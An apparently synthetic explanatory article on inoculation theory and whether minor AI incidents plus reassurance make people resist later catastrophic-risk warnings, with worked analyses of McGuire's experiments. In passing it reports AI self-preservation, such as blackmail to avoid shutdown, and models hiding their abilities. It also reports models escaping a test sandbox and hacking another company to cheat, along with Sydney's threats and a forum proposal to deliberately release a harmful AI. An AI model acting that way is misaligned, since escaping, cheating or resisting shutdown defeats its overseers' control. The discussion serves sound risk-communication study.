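# Inoculation theory and whether minor AI incidents make people resist later warnings of catastrophe

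## Inoculation theory in outline and what it would mean for AI risk

Inoculation theory is a social psychology account of how people come to resist persuasion. The American psychologist William McGuire tested it in experiments he began publishing in 1961. He proposed that a person who meets a weak attack on a belief, along with a refutation, is more likely to keep the belief when a strong attack comes later. Researchers have since applied the idea to election campaigns, smoking prevention, advertising and the fight against misinformation.

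Inoculation theory also bears on how people respond to warnings about AI. If people repeatedly hear about small AI failures, and are told each time that the problem is under control, they might become more willing to listen to later arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Or they might become harder to persuade, much as a vaccinated person is harder to infect, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that they would.

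McGuire himself made the comparison with vaccines. A vaccine contains a virus too weak to make anyone ill but strong enough to make the body produce antibodies, which then protect against the virus at full strength. Van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton (2020) write in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* that a weakened challenge to a belief should likewise trigger a protective response, such as more critical thinking, without changing the person's position.

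McGuire thought some beliefs need this treatment more than others. He supposed that people tend to protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them, and that they seldom build up reasons of their own. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, described such a believer as very confident but very vulnerable to counterarguments, like someone "raised in a germ-free environment". The extreme case is a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people have hardly ever heard it attacked. McGuire used truisms about health, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. In a companion paper from the same year, he described people who hold such beliefs as unpracticed in defending them.

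Fransen, Mollen and colleagues recount in *Sixty Years Later*, a 2023 replication of McGuire's first inoculation experiment, that psychologists of McGuire's time worked mostly on what makes a message persuasive. McGuire asked how a belief could survive such a message, which hardly anyone had studied. The Korean War had given the question some urgency, because a small group of American prisoners of war had chosen to stay with their captors and many people at home attributed this to brainwashing.

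### The four parts of an inoculation study

Every inoculation study needs a belief that participants already hold, a weakened attack on it with a refutation, a later strong attack, and a final measurement of the belief. One belief McGuire used was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Students read about a page that described this as obviously true, mentioned two occasional objections (yearly visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization among doctors), and rebutted both in detail. A message that states counterarguments to a belief and answers them is called a refutational defence.

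The strong attack was about as long. It opened with the claim that modern research was beginning to cast doubt on the belief, then developed two objections at length without rebuttal. These could be the same objections the students had already seen. So in this design, an attack is "weakened" mainly because a rebuttal accompanies it. At the end, the students marked how far they agreed with the belief on a 15-point scale.

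Other students got a supportive defence, which gives reasons for a belief (for example, that regular check-ups catch illness early) without mentioning counterarguments. This comparison matters because any friendly message might help, and the theory requires the weakened attack to have an effect that support alone does not. Fransen and colleagues call the comparison essential and note that only about half of the studies in a 2010 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments) included it.

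Two further terms, threat and counterarguing, describe what is supposed to happen in the reader's mind. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) defines threat as people's recognition that their existing position is vulnerable, which is narrower than the word's everyday meaning. A student who learns that there are objections to yearly check-ups experiences threat in this sense without being afraid. Threat is meant to motivate counterarguing, in which people produce their own objections to a persuasive message. A researcher can provoke threat with an outright forewarning ("people will try to change your mind about this") or by raising a counterargument to the person's position.

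Much of the current research is called prebunking, which means inoculating people against misinformation by warning them of false claims or manipulative techniques before they encounter them. The term fits cases in which the later message is false, but inoculation would protect a mistaken belief against a sound argument in the same way. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had not necessarily considered the evidence when writing his messages, and that they should give the messages no credence.

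### Measuring resistance

Resistance is the share of a strong attack's effect that a prior defence prevents. A simple formula for it needs three groups of people:

R = (belief after defence and attack − belief after attack alone) / (belief with no attack − belief after attack alone)

The denominator is the damage the attack does to undefended people, and the numerator is how much of that damage the defence prevents. If the defended group ends up as confident as people who never saw the attack, protection is complete and R = 1. If it ends up only as confident as the undefended group, R = 0.

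McGuire's study had both of the comparison groups needed for the formula. Students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44 on the 15-point scale, and those who read only the attack averaged 9.94, so the attack lowered the average by 2.50 points. One of the defended groups read a refutation, then some supporting reasons, and then an attack with new objections. It averaged 11.19, which is 1.25 points higher than the attack-only group. The defence therefore prevented half of the 2.50-point drop, which gives R = 0.5.

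Both comparison groups are necessary. If defended people resist an attack, the defence may have worked or the attack may have been weak, and only a comparison with an undefended group can show which. R can also be negative. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (Compton and van der Linden, 2026) describes an experiment in which Compton tried to inoculate people against late-night television jokes about a politician. The treatment gave no protection and in some cases left the politician worse off, perhaps because people were surprised to be warned about comedy.

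### The same parts in the case of AI

The belief in question is "AI is under control", held by an ordinary member of the public. The weakened attack is a minor AI incident, meaning a real failure or misbehaviour of an AI system that caused only limited, contained harm. Reassurance from a company, an official or a commentator serves as the refutation. The strong attack is a catastrophic-risk argument, which claims that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower very many people. A study would then measure how strongly the person still believes that AI is under control.

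The immunization hypothesis is the claim that minor AI incidents plus reassurance make people resist later catastrophic-risk arguments.

Many people expect the reverse, that an incident will act as a warning shot, alerting people to a larger danger and moving them to act. Events in 2026 show how an incident can lead directly to warnings of a larger danger. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into another company to cheat on their test, though nobody had told them to. More AI experts then warned of very serious security risks and called for ways to slow the development of more powerful models. A reader who learns of the incident and the warnings together, without a rebuttal to either, sees only an attack on the belief that AI is under control. Inoculation would require someone to answer the worry before the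 reader encounters the stronger argument.

Reassurance has the form of a refutational defence only if it includes the reasons for worry and a reply to them. Suppose a model has escaped from its test environment. The company might acknowledge that people fear a more capable model could escape for good, and then explain why its containment would hold against that model too. This is refuting reassurance. If the company announces only that it has closed the gap and that the public is safe, it offers bare reassurance, which leaves the reasons for worry unanswered. Bare reassurance is closer to a supportive defence, and often a thin one, since it may offer no reasons at all.

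McGuire's weakened attacks were written arguments, whereas AI incidents are events. *Immunizing with information* (Weiler, Matt and Hess, 2021) counts weakened versions of "arguments or events" as inoculation and reports a randomized experiment on minor AI failures. Its 558 participants used a customer-service chatbot that failed to give a meaningful response. Beforehand, some had read a message that admitted such failures could occur, played down their seriousness and offered a way around them. When the message described the chatbot's performance as low, the failure did less to drive users away. This is probably the closest the older literature comes to the AI case, but the order is different. In the chatbot study, the weak dose was a message that prepared users for a failure. Under the immunization hypothesis, the failure is itself the weak dose, and it prepares people to resist an argument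 about something far worse that has not happened.

It is harder to say whether people believe that AI is under control in the first place. The belief is hardly a truism in 2026, when newspapers attack it weekly. McGuire suspected that some of his findings would not carry over to controversial beliefs, because people who hold such beliefs already know that the beliefs are open to attack. Compton and van der Linden note that later researchers did extend the method to contested subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Some researchers have also tried it on people who don't hold the position the researcher wants to protect, which they call therapeutic rather than preventive inoculation. A reassurance may persuade someone who thought AI was out of control, but whether it also protects the new opinion is a separate question.

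A claim that AI incidents inoculate the public needs to specify which belief they protect and against what, because the same incident can protect opposing beliefs. The course plan in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) has learners deliberately encounter AI failures as the stakes rise, first in creative tasks, then in factual ones, then in personal ones. A student whom a chatbot has flattered into agreement is supposed to learn to recognize the pattern next time. Here too the failures are the weak dose, but they strengthen wariness of AI, and the later attack is a chatbot's own attempt to mislead. Someone inoculated this way might well be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risk.

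### Present worry and response to later arguments

An AI incident can change how worried people are now and how much a later argument persuades them. Only the second effect is inoculation, and the two need not occur together.

Opinion polls mostly measure present worry. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These figures don't show what the same people would think after hearing a detailed case that AI might kill them, or whether earlier incidents and reassurances had made them more or less open to it.

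In a hypothetical study, people rate their belief that AI is under control from 0 to 100, before and after they hear an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

| What people met earlier | Before the argument | After the argument | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Incident and reassurance, case A | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Incident and reassurance, case B | 70 | 50 | 20 |

In case A, the incident has frightened people. A pollster would find belief in control down by 10 points and might well call the incident a warning shot. Yet the later argument hardly changes their belief, so the immunization hypothesis is right about this group. In case B, the reassurance has left people calmer than if nothing had happened. The argument still lowers their belief in control by 20 points, as it does among people who never heard of the incident, so they have not become more resistant to it.

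The formula for R does not separate these cases by itself. It gives 0.4 for case A and 0.5 for case B, although only the people in case A resisted anything. R compares where people finish, so it measures resistance cleanly only if the defence leaves belief about where it was before any attack. This was roughly true on average for McGuire's truisms, because belief was already near the top of the scale. Students who read a defence and no attack averaged 12.76, against 12.44 for those who read nothing. A disputed belief about AI has much more room to move in both directions, so one also has to look at how far belief falls after the attack.

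McGuire found that the supportive defence strengthened beliefs the most immediately but protected them the least from the attack that followed. Fransen and colleagues measured belief twice, right after the treatment and again after an attack two to seven days later. Before the attack, students who had read supporting arguments scored 13.38 out of 15, and those who had read refuted objections scored 12.91. If the researchers had measured belief only at the end, they could not have distinguished this early gap from a difference in resistance. They recommend that future studies measure belief before the treatment, after it, and after the attack.

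Neither a rise nor a fall in public worry after an AI incident is therefore enough to show whether the immunization hypothesis is true. A direct test would randomly assign people to read either about a minor incident and the reassurance that followed, or about something unrelated, and would later give both groups the same argument about catastrophic risk. The hypothesis predicts that the argument will be less persuasive to the group that read about the incident.

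## The argument that minor AI failures would immunize the public

The immunization hypothesis entered the debate about AI as an objection to causing AI failures on purpose. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have suggested that a severe but survivable accident could frighten the public and governments into restraining the technology, and a few have asked whether someone should cause one. In a 2024 paper, Roman Yampolskiy drew on inoculation theory to argue against doing so.

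The fire alarm comparison is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for many years. In a passage that a reader quotes in the online discussion *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a fire alarm from smoke. Smoke under a door is evidence of a fire, but people can argue about it, and while they argue nobody has to get up. An alarm produces "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". Yudkowsky expects AI to produce only evidence that people can dispute, like the smoke. People who hope an accident will prompt action think a bad enough one would serve as the alarm.

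Inoculation theory gives a reason to expect that an AI accident staged to break the public's belief that AI is under control would strengthen that belief instead. Anyone who stages such an accident has to keep it small enough to survive and be able to end it, so the public would see an AI system do harm and then see people stop it. For someone who believes that AI is under control, the harm is an attack on the belief and the containment is a reply to that attack. When a researcher later argues that a more capable system could kill everyone, this person can answer that AI has run out of control before and engineers shut it down.

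The size of the accident is also a problem for the plan. A large accident is more likely to alarm people, but it does more harm and could escape containment. A small one is easier to contain, but it is also more like a vaccine and may make people resist later warnings. So the plan looks least likely to work with small accidents, the only ones for which anyone might be tempted to defend it.

This reasoning depends little on whether the accident is deliberate. If a company's model misbehaves by mistake and the company contains and explains the problem, the public goes through the same sequence. Intent would matter mainly if people learned that worried activists had staged the accident, because they would then have a further reason to distrust the next warning.

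A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, proposed the plan under the title *Vaccination against ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human). The post argues that people mostly learn by making mistakes, but the first AI catastrophe would probably be the last. It therefore suggests releasing an AI that is powerful "but not too powerful", with an explicitly evil purpose, and admits that this would be extremely risky. Replies were critical. One reader called it "the most super-villain plan I have ever seen on here", but saw something in the idea if the catastrophe could be simulated. Another replied that in fiction, villains are usually the ones who invent an external enemy to create unity at home.

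The post's writer hopes that the accident will work like a vaccine against superintelligence by leaving humanity wary, whereas Yampolskiy worries that people would become resistant to the warning. Another LessWrong post, *A possible AI-inoculation due to early “robot uprising”*, also uses the comparison in the hopeful sense, but for an accident that nobody plans. In its scenario, a swarm of AI agents of nearly human ability gets hold of a great deal of computing power, perhaps during a research project, and does enough damage to change the course of AI development before AI can wipe everyone out. Both sides accept the comparison with vaccination but disagree about which belief a contained accident would strengthen.

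### Weak arguments and bad explanations

Informal versions of the worry are older than Yampolskiy's paper. The best known, Scott Alexander's essay *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), is not about AI. Its title refers to the mild disease that doctors once gave people to protect them from smallpox. Alexander imagines a Christian who hears that Jesus was just a copy of the god Mithras, learns from a history book that this is wrong, and concludes that atheists say stupid things. The Christian then takes the next argument against Christianity less seriously.

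This differs from McGuire's experiments in two ways. Believers find a refutation themselves, because the argument is so poor, instead of being given one. They also become resistant to a kind of speaker, so they are less willing to listen to an atheist who has never mentioned Mithras because another atheist did. If the same thing happens with AI, people could stop listening to a careful researcher because another one was careless.

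Alexander was criticizing the hobby of debunking homeopathy and moon-landing hoax theories. He feared that people who do this a hundred times come to think that false beliefs are always easy to spot and that checking their own side's claims is a waste of time. He worried that "we are vaccinating people against doubt", but cited no experiment showing this. He expected the habit to matter when someone has to doubt something that all their family and friends consider obvious, but not on dispassionate questions such as which theory of the universe is correct. An engineer whose colleagues all think AI is safe would probably need more of that sort of doubt to accept an argument about catastrophic risk than someone with no stake in the matter.

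People on LessWrong, where Alexander's essay was well known, later adopted the name "idea inoculation" for a related effect. When someone explains a complicated idea quickly or badly, the listener remembers a crude version, then mistakes a later, better explanation for the crude one and dismisses it. The risk is greatest when many steps separate what the listener already accepts from what the speaker wants to convey, which people on the forum call a large inferential distance. One suggestion was to put off explaining such an idea until the listener has the time and energy to consider it.

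Suppose someone first encounters the idea of AI catastrophe in a film where robots come to hate people. They dismiss it, sensibly, because computer programs don't hate anyone. Years later, a researcher argues that a very capable system could do enormous harm while pursuing some goal, without hating anyone. The listener mistakes this for the film's idea and raises the same objection, which doesn't apply to the researcher's argument.

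A bad explanation can also put people off without giving them arguments against a good one. Some listeners lose interest because they feel they already understand the idea. The outcome for the researcher is much the same, but calling this inoculation uses the word loosely, because nobody has attacked or defended a belief.

### Failures that look harmless

In these examples the weak dose is a poor argument. The immunization hypothesis needs an event to have the same effect, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has explained why an early AI failure might be weak in the way a bad argument is. People who doubt the danger often say they will start to care after a warning shot, such as a model that tries to deceive someone but does no real harm. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), Branwen replies that such an event will by definition look "amateurish, incompetent, and perhaps even adorable", like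 a small child coldly threatening to kill you.

Branwen continues that adults can laugh at the child because children almost always grow up into normal, moral adults. Parents would find the same threat chilling if they had reason to expect their child to become a strong thirty-year-old with the self-control of a three-year-old. The assumption that makes the child's threat laughable may not hold for AI, because nothing comparable guarantees that an AI system's successors will turn out well.

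Branwen's main example is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Sydney threatened users, but people found the threats funny because it plainly could not carry them out. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Fans set Sydney's words to music and shared jokes about it, and when later models showed similar behaviour, it was no longer news. Branwen concludes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since people can disagree about whether the same incident was a narrow escape or a trivial fault, already fixed.

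Much of this describes people getting used to something, which can happen without any refutation. But Branwen also imagines people arguing that nothing terrible happened any time Sydney misbehaved, and that the pessimists are therefore wrong. Someone who reasons this way has taken a counterargument from the incidents and can use it against the next argument about catastrophic risk. This is much closer to what McGuire meant by inoculation than boredom is.

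*The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closest to an informal statement of the immunization hypothesis. It describes how the most easily alarmed person can raise an alarm too early. Others dismiss the alarm, correctly, because the technology of the day is too weak to justify it. After that, nobody can easily raise it again, even when the technology has improved. The name refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

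Yudkowsky and Soares think this has already happened with AI consciousness. In science fiction, a machine that claims to have feelings forces the heroes to take notice. When real models began to claim this, companies told them to treat the question as open. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the models were not conscious, but say this is beside the point. They expect the same pattern with AI systems that deceive people or try to escape. Such behavior has already occurred in small, unimpressive ways, "and now the researchers are inoculated against concern".

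In their account, the dismissal is correct when people first make it. Someone who said in 2022 that a chatbot was too weak to be dangerous may well have been right, but the same answer could be wrong about a later system. If inoculation works here, people would keep dismissing the danger after their reasons for doing so no longer applied. Ridiculing someone, however, does not rebut their reasons. People who saw what happened to Lemoine may have learned only that raising the subject is embarrassing, which could keep them quiet without making them any harder to persuade.

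### The case for expecting alarm

Other writers think that lesser failures will help people see the danger in time. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that before any truly belligerent machines there will be somewhat less intelligent and belligerent ones, and before those "the really grumpy machines". Schneier infers that we will see new security risks coming long before they arrive.

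An incident might also make it respectable to worry. A person who has kept quiet about AI risk for fear of sounding foolish can bring it up once everyone has read the same news. A politician who would hesitate to regulate because of a forecast has an easier case after something has gone wrong. The Sydney episode, which Branwen watched turn into a joke, may have helped to make at least one prominent sceptic more worried. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had long doubted that chatbots were intelligent, said in a podcast interview soon afterwards that he had become more concerned about their dangers, though he had not changed his mind about their intelligence. He pointed in particular to how hastily OpenAI and Microsoft had released their systems and to the pressure this put on Google.

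Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor catastrophe could provoke a harsh response, but argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that this would happen only if people had prepared for it. They cite the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Some members of the US government already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and the attacks of September 11 gave them an excuse, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Similarly, an AI accident might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development take a similar view, and conclude that they should work to persuade people in the same way whether or not an accident is coming.

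Yudkowsky and Soares cite the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a shock that people did not use to push through reform. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Experts still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance that one did should have been enough to end the riskiest research, yet in August 2025 that research continued around the world with few restrictions. They add that the subject has become more politicized, so a ban may now be harder to achieve.

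They also expect people to read an AI accident as evidence of some other problem. They argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that humans could stop, so any accident we survive will almost certainly involve a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that the companies must hurry to build better defences. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution is a smarter model.

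Misreading of this kind would make a warning shot less effective, but it isn't inoculation. People who blame the terrorist have had no practice in defending their belief that AI itself is under control. A later argument about AI escaping human control might move them just as much as if the incident had never happened. The same goes for people who never hear of an incident or pay no attention to it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on an effective altruism forum, complains that models have hidden their abilities and used blackmail to avoid being shut down, and that most of the public has taken in very little of this. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe the world's reaction to such signs as "a collective shrug", though they wrote before the incidents of 2026, which did lead to calls for slowing AI development. Such a reaction could mean either that people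 have become resistant or that they were never interested.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with spaceflight suggests that AI companies have less basis for reassuring the public after a failure than NASA had. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out the probable causes, from worn wiring to the pure oxygen in the cabin, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. If they are right, a company can truthfully say that it has reduced a problem, but it will struggle to explain why a more capable model would not have the same problem in a worse form. It could still persuade people with a poor explanation.

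### Exposure to AI failures as a lesson in distrust

The course plan in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* uses AI failures for the opposite purpose, to make learners trust AI less readily. Aleksey Komissarov, who designed it, expects learners to start out enthusiastic, become disillusioned when AI fails, and end up able to judge when to accept its output, when to check it and when to ask a human expert. He thinks a warning that AI makes things up is only a supportive defence, and that a student who has been fooled will be better protected than one who has only heard the warning.

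Komissarov illustrates this with two students from a programming course that enrolled 57 people in autumn 2025. The first let an AI design a whole application and did not review the result. During a live demonstration, the program ran but gave wrong answers without any sign of error, an experience the student called "humiliating". From then on, the student designed the structure, wrote the tests, and left only individual functions to the AI. The second student asked an AI about the statistical method in a data project and received a lot of praise, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic mistake. The second student now asks the AI what is wrong with a piece of work before asking whether it is good.

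This is weak evidence, as Komissarov acknowledges. The course had no control group, he made his observations informally, and he knew what he hoped to find. He also notes that classical inoculation protects an attitude people already have, whereas his course is meant to build a new skill. A student who learns when to double-check a chatbot may not have formed any view about human extinction.

Still, the course suggests that the effect of a failure may depend on who explains it. Komissarov's students suffer the consequences themselves, and their teacher presents the failure as typical of how these systems work, which gives them reasons to expect more failures. Under the immunization hypothesis, people read about a failure that happened to someone else, and a company gives them reasons not to expect more by telling them that it was an exception and is now fixed.

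### Five premises

The immunization hypothesis, together with the practical conclusion that incidents would leave the public less open to warnings on balance, depends on five premises.

1. People hold the belief to be protected. Before the incident, they must think that AI is under control.

2. The incident works as a weakened attack on that belief. It has to show people that AI might not be under control, and most of them must go on believing that it is. A chatbot's comical threat may be too feeble for this and a disaster with thousands of deaths too strong, while an accident that everyone blames on terrorists attacks a different belief.

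3. The reassurance refutes the attack. Bare reassurance would not be enough, and people must accept the answer they are given.

4. The resistance carries over to different and stronger arguments, and it lasts. Someone whom a company has reassured about a misbehaving chatbot would have to resist, perhaps years later, an argument about a system that can outwit its developers.

5. The resistance outweighs any alarm that the incident itself causes.

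The last premise comes down to a subtraction. Let *a* be the number of points by which the incident and reassurance lower people's belief that AI is under control. Let *d*₀ be the fall that a later catastrophic-risk argument causes in people who never heard of the incident, and *d*₁ the fall it causes in people who did. The incident leaves people more confident in the end only if

*d*₀ − *d*₁ > *a*

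In the hypothetical case A from the previous section, *a* was 10 and the saving was 18, so people finished 8 points more confident than those who had heard only the argument. If the incident had been more frightening and had lowered belief from 60 to 35, people with the same resistance would have finished at 33. The argument would have lowered their belief by only 2 points, as the hypothesis predicts, but they would still be more worried than people who had never heard of the incident.

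## McGuire's experiments with weakened attacks

The immunization hypothesis requires resistance to spread from one argument to another. In the early 1960s McGuire and his colleagues tested whether refuting some objections to a belief also protects it against others. Their experiments gave conflicting results, and McGuire thought this was because people need time to build up their defences.

### One session and four health beliefs

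The 1961 experiment used as an example in the opening section had 168 participants, all students in an introductory psychology course at the University of Illinois. McGuire used four truisms about health. Two were the beliefs about brushing teeth and seeing a doctor. The others were that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early and that penicillin has almost always benefited mankind. Foster reports in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (1968) that most students in McGuire's preliminary surveys marked the very top of the scale for statements like these.

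Each student attended one two-hour session covering all four beliefs, with a different combination of messages for each. A student might read a refutation and then an attack for one belief, and only an attack for another. McGuire disguised the purpose of the messages by telling students that he was developing a test of analytical thinking for choosing senior government staff. Each message was about 600 words, and students had five minutes with it and had to underline the most important clause in every paragraph. Afterwards they responded to four statements about each belief, and McGuire averaged the four answers on his 15-point scale.

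McGuire wrote two pairs of objections to each belief so that he could compare familiar arguments with new ones. For yearly check-ups, the first pair was the points about crowded medical facilities and specialization. The second was that check-ups would turn people into hypochondriacs, and that people with symptoms would wait for their next check-up instead of seeing a doctor at once. Some students read a refutation of the first pair, then an attack that used the same pair. Others read a refutation of the second pair, then that same attack, so its arguments were new to them. McGuire used every pair in both roles, so the new arguments were no stronger overall than the familiar ones.

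### Familiar arguments and new ones

The table gives McGuire's averages for students who read both a defence and an attack. R is again the share of the attack's 2.50-point effect (a drop from 12.44 to 9.94) that the defence prevented. Where the defence came after the attack, the last column gives the share it repaired.

| Defence | Arguments in the attack | Belief, defence first | R | Belief, attack first | Share repaired |
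|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Refuted | 12.16 | 0.89 | 12.31 | 0.95 |
| Refutation | New | 9.96 | 0.01 | 9.62 | −0.13 |
| Support | New | 10.54 | 0.24 | 10.42 | 0.19 |
| Refutation, then support | Refuted | 11.35 | 0.56 | 12.20 | 0.90 |
| Refutation, then support | New | 11.19 | 0.50 | 11.50 | 0.62 |
| Support, then refutation | Refuted | 11.68 | 0.70 | 12.18 | 0.90 |
| Support, then refutation | New | 11.30 | 0.54 | 11.81 | 0.75 |

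A refutation gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had answered:

R = (12.16 − 9.94) / (12.44 − 9.94) = 2.22 / 2.50 ≈ 0.89

Against new arguments it gave practically none:

R = (9.96 − 9.94) / (12.44 − 9.94) = 0.02 / 2.50 ≈ 0.01

The argument that check-ups would overwhelm clinics persuaded students who had just learned why check-ups do not cause hypochondria as much, on average, as it persuaded students who had read no defence.

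Students who read a supportive defence as well as a refutation resisted new arguments much better. Together the two messages prevented about half of the damage, whichever came first. The supportive defence alone prevented about a quarter, too little for McGuire to rule out chance. He thought that people pay little attention to reasons for something they consider obvious, but want those reasons once a refutation has shown them that their belief has critics.

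The R of 0.01 may be the result of two effects that cancelled out. Students who read a refutation and no attack averaged 11.30, 1.14 points below students who read nothing. The attack with new arguments lowered the average to 9.96 among students who had read a refutation, a fall of 1.34 points, compared with 2.50 among undefended students. Taken at face value, the refutation unsettled people and also made them more resistant, by almost the same amount. In the previous section's subtraction, *a* was 1.14 and *d*₀ − *d*₁ was 1.16.

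However, the 11.30 may be low by chance. McGuire did not find that the refutation alone significantly changed belief, and some of his averages came from as few as 24 students. Students who read the refutation and then an attack on the same points averaged 12.16, which means they were more confident than those who read the refutation without an attack. That would be strange if the refutation had really lowered belief by more than a point.

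### Minutes and days

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis had meanwhile found that refuting some arguments against a belief can also protect it against new ones. They had expected this "generalized immunization effect", as they called it in an abstract that appears in the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021).

Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, gives the figures for this experiment. Students who read nothing averaged 13.23, and those who read only the attack averaged 5.73. Students who read a refutation of different arguments a week before the attack averaged 8.70.

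R = (8.70 − 5.73) / (13.23 − 5.73) = 2.97 / 7.50 ≈ 0.40

Students who had read a refutation of the same arguments used in the attack did not do significantly better than those who had read a refutation of different ones. The protection was far from complete. Even the students with a defence ended up close to the middle of the scale, 4.53 points below those who had read nothing.

Papageorgis and McGuire also had students rate the attack's credibility out of 70. Students with no defence gave it an average of 53.69, and those who had read a refutation of its arguments gave it 45.20. Students who had read a refutation of other arguments rated it about as low. Having seen some objections fail, they apparently took the next ones less seriously. Scott Alexander feared something similar in his essay about the Christian and the Mithras argument. A person who has watched a company rebut one worry about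 AI might likewise give the next worry less credit, even though the company has not answered it.

McGuire attributed the conflict between the two experiments to the difference in delay before the attack. A refutation motivates people to look for reasons to hold their belief, but they are out of practice at defending a truism, so finding reasons takes time. Participants had a week to do this in the experiment with Papageorgis, but in his single-session experiment the attack followed within minutes, before anyone could have found such reasons.

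McGuire predicted that protection against new arguments would first grow, then fade as people lost the motivation to keep strengthening their belief. He saw some indirect support for this in his own results. A supportive message immediately gives people reasons for their belief, so they don't need extra days to strengthen it. Students who read one along with the refutation resisted new arguments in the same session.

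The two experiments are hard to compare directly because they differed in more than timing. The attack alone lowered belief three times as much in the experiment with the week's delay. McGuire published a better test in 1962, in which he varied the delay within a single experiment. According to Vinson, students resisted new arguments better two days after reading a refutation than immediately after, as McGuire had predicted. Their resistance to the refuted arguments was about the same after two days but significantly weaker after a week.

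There is less evidence that people spent the time developing their own arguments. Papageorgis and McGuire asked students to write down arguments against the attack. Students who had read a refutation wrote slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Judges also rated their arguments slightly better, at 3.19 out of 5 against 3.01 for students with no defence. Vinson doubts that these ratings mean much, because the judges were high school teachers with no training in assessing arguments. The drop in the attack's credibility was much clearer, but students could have rated the attack less credible without thinking of any new argument.

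McGuire also compared students who read a refutation with students who had to write one themselves. Reading gave better protection when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, presumably because the ready-made refutation was better than most students' own, but writing gave better protection when the arguments were new. Similarly, someone who has had to find answers while arguing with friends about whether AI is under control may be better prepared for an unfamiliar argument than someone who has only read a company's statement.

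### Refutation compared with support

McGuire and Papageorgis compared refutational with supportive defences in the 1961 experiment that Fransen and colleagues later replicated. The attack came two days after the defence. Vinson reports that belief averaged 12.62 among students who read no messages and 6.64 among those who read only the attack. Students who read a supportive defence averaged 7.39 after the attack, so R was about 0.13. Those who read a refutation averaged 10.2 or 10.3 (Vinson's text and table differ slightly), so R was about 0.6.

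Here too, reading worked better than writing. Among students with a refutational defence, those who read it averaged more than 11 after the attack, while those who had to write their own averaged between 9 and 9.5. Students found the writing difficult. Foster notes that without an outline to follow, about half of them produced at most one defensive argument. They had only minutes to write, so people may still find arguments over several days, as McGuire thought, but the result suggests that they don't have many ready beforehand.

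The comparison also gave refutation an advantage, because the attack used the same arguments that the refutation had answered. When McGuire used new arguments in the single-session experiment, the supportive defence did slightly better than the refutation (10.54 against 9.96), though the difference was not significant. Much of refutation's apparent superiority may therefore come from giving people the answers to the attack in advance, rather than from strengthening the belief more generally.

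Students who read the supportive defence seemed very secure in their beliefs when no attack followed. They averaged about 14.3, compared with about 13.9 for students who read a refutation. An attack lowered the supportive group's average by almost 7 points, but lowered that of undefended students by only 6. McGuire later called this the "paper tiger" effect. Reassurance alone could likewise make people more confident that AI is under control without making them any harder to persuade.

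Fransen and colleagues replicated this experiment and found the same overall pattern. They used two beliefs, one from McGuire's day about antibiotics and a newer one about the importance of investing in education. Their final sample was 679 students at three Dutch universities, each assigned to one kind of defence for both beliefs. After the attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read a refutation, 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments, and 2.22 among those with no defence.

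The refutation therefore reduced the fall by a little over a third. Most of the benefit came from the belief about education, which fell 1.74 points with a refutation and 3.04 with no defence. For antibiotics, where the researchers reused McGuire's old texts, the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, and the difference was not significant. Fransen and colleagues add that McGuire and Papageorgis reported too few statistics to be sure how large the original effect was. For the same reason, a 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation research left out all of McGuire's work.

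### Answers that come after the attack

In half of the defended conditions of the single-session experiment, students read the attack before the defence. McGuire expected this order to work better because the attack would shock people into taking the defence seriously. Overall, the order made hardly any difference. The largest gap was among students who read both a refutation and supportive arguments. They averaged 11.93 when the attack came first and 11.40 when the defences came first, but this gap could well have arisen by chance.

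People usually hear about an AI incident before they hear the company's reassurance. The news may reduce their belief that AI is under control, and the company then has to restore that belief. McGuire's results suggest that it can, at least if it answers quickly. A refutation that came after the attack and answered the same arguments restored almost all of the lost belief.

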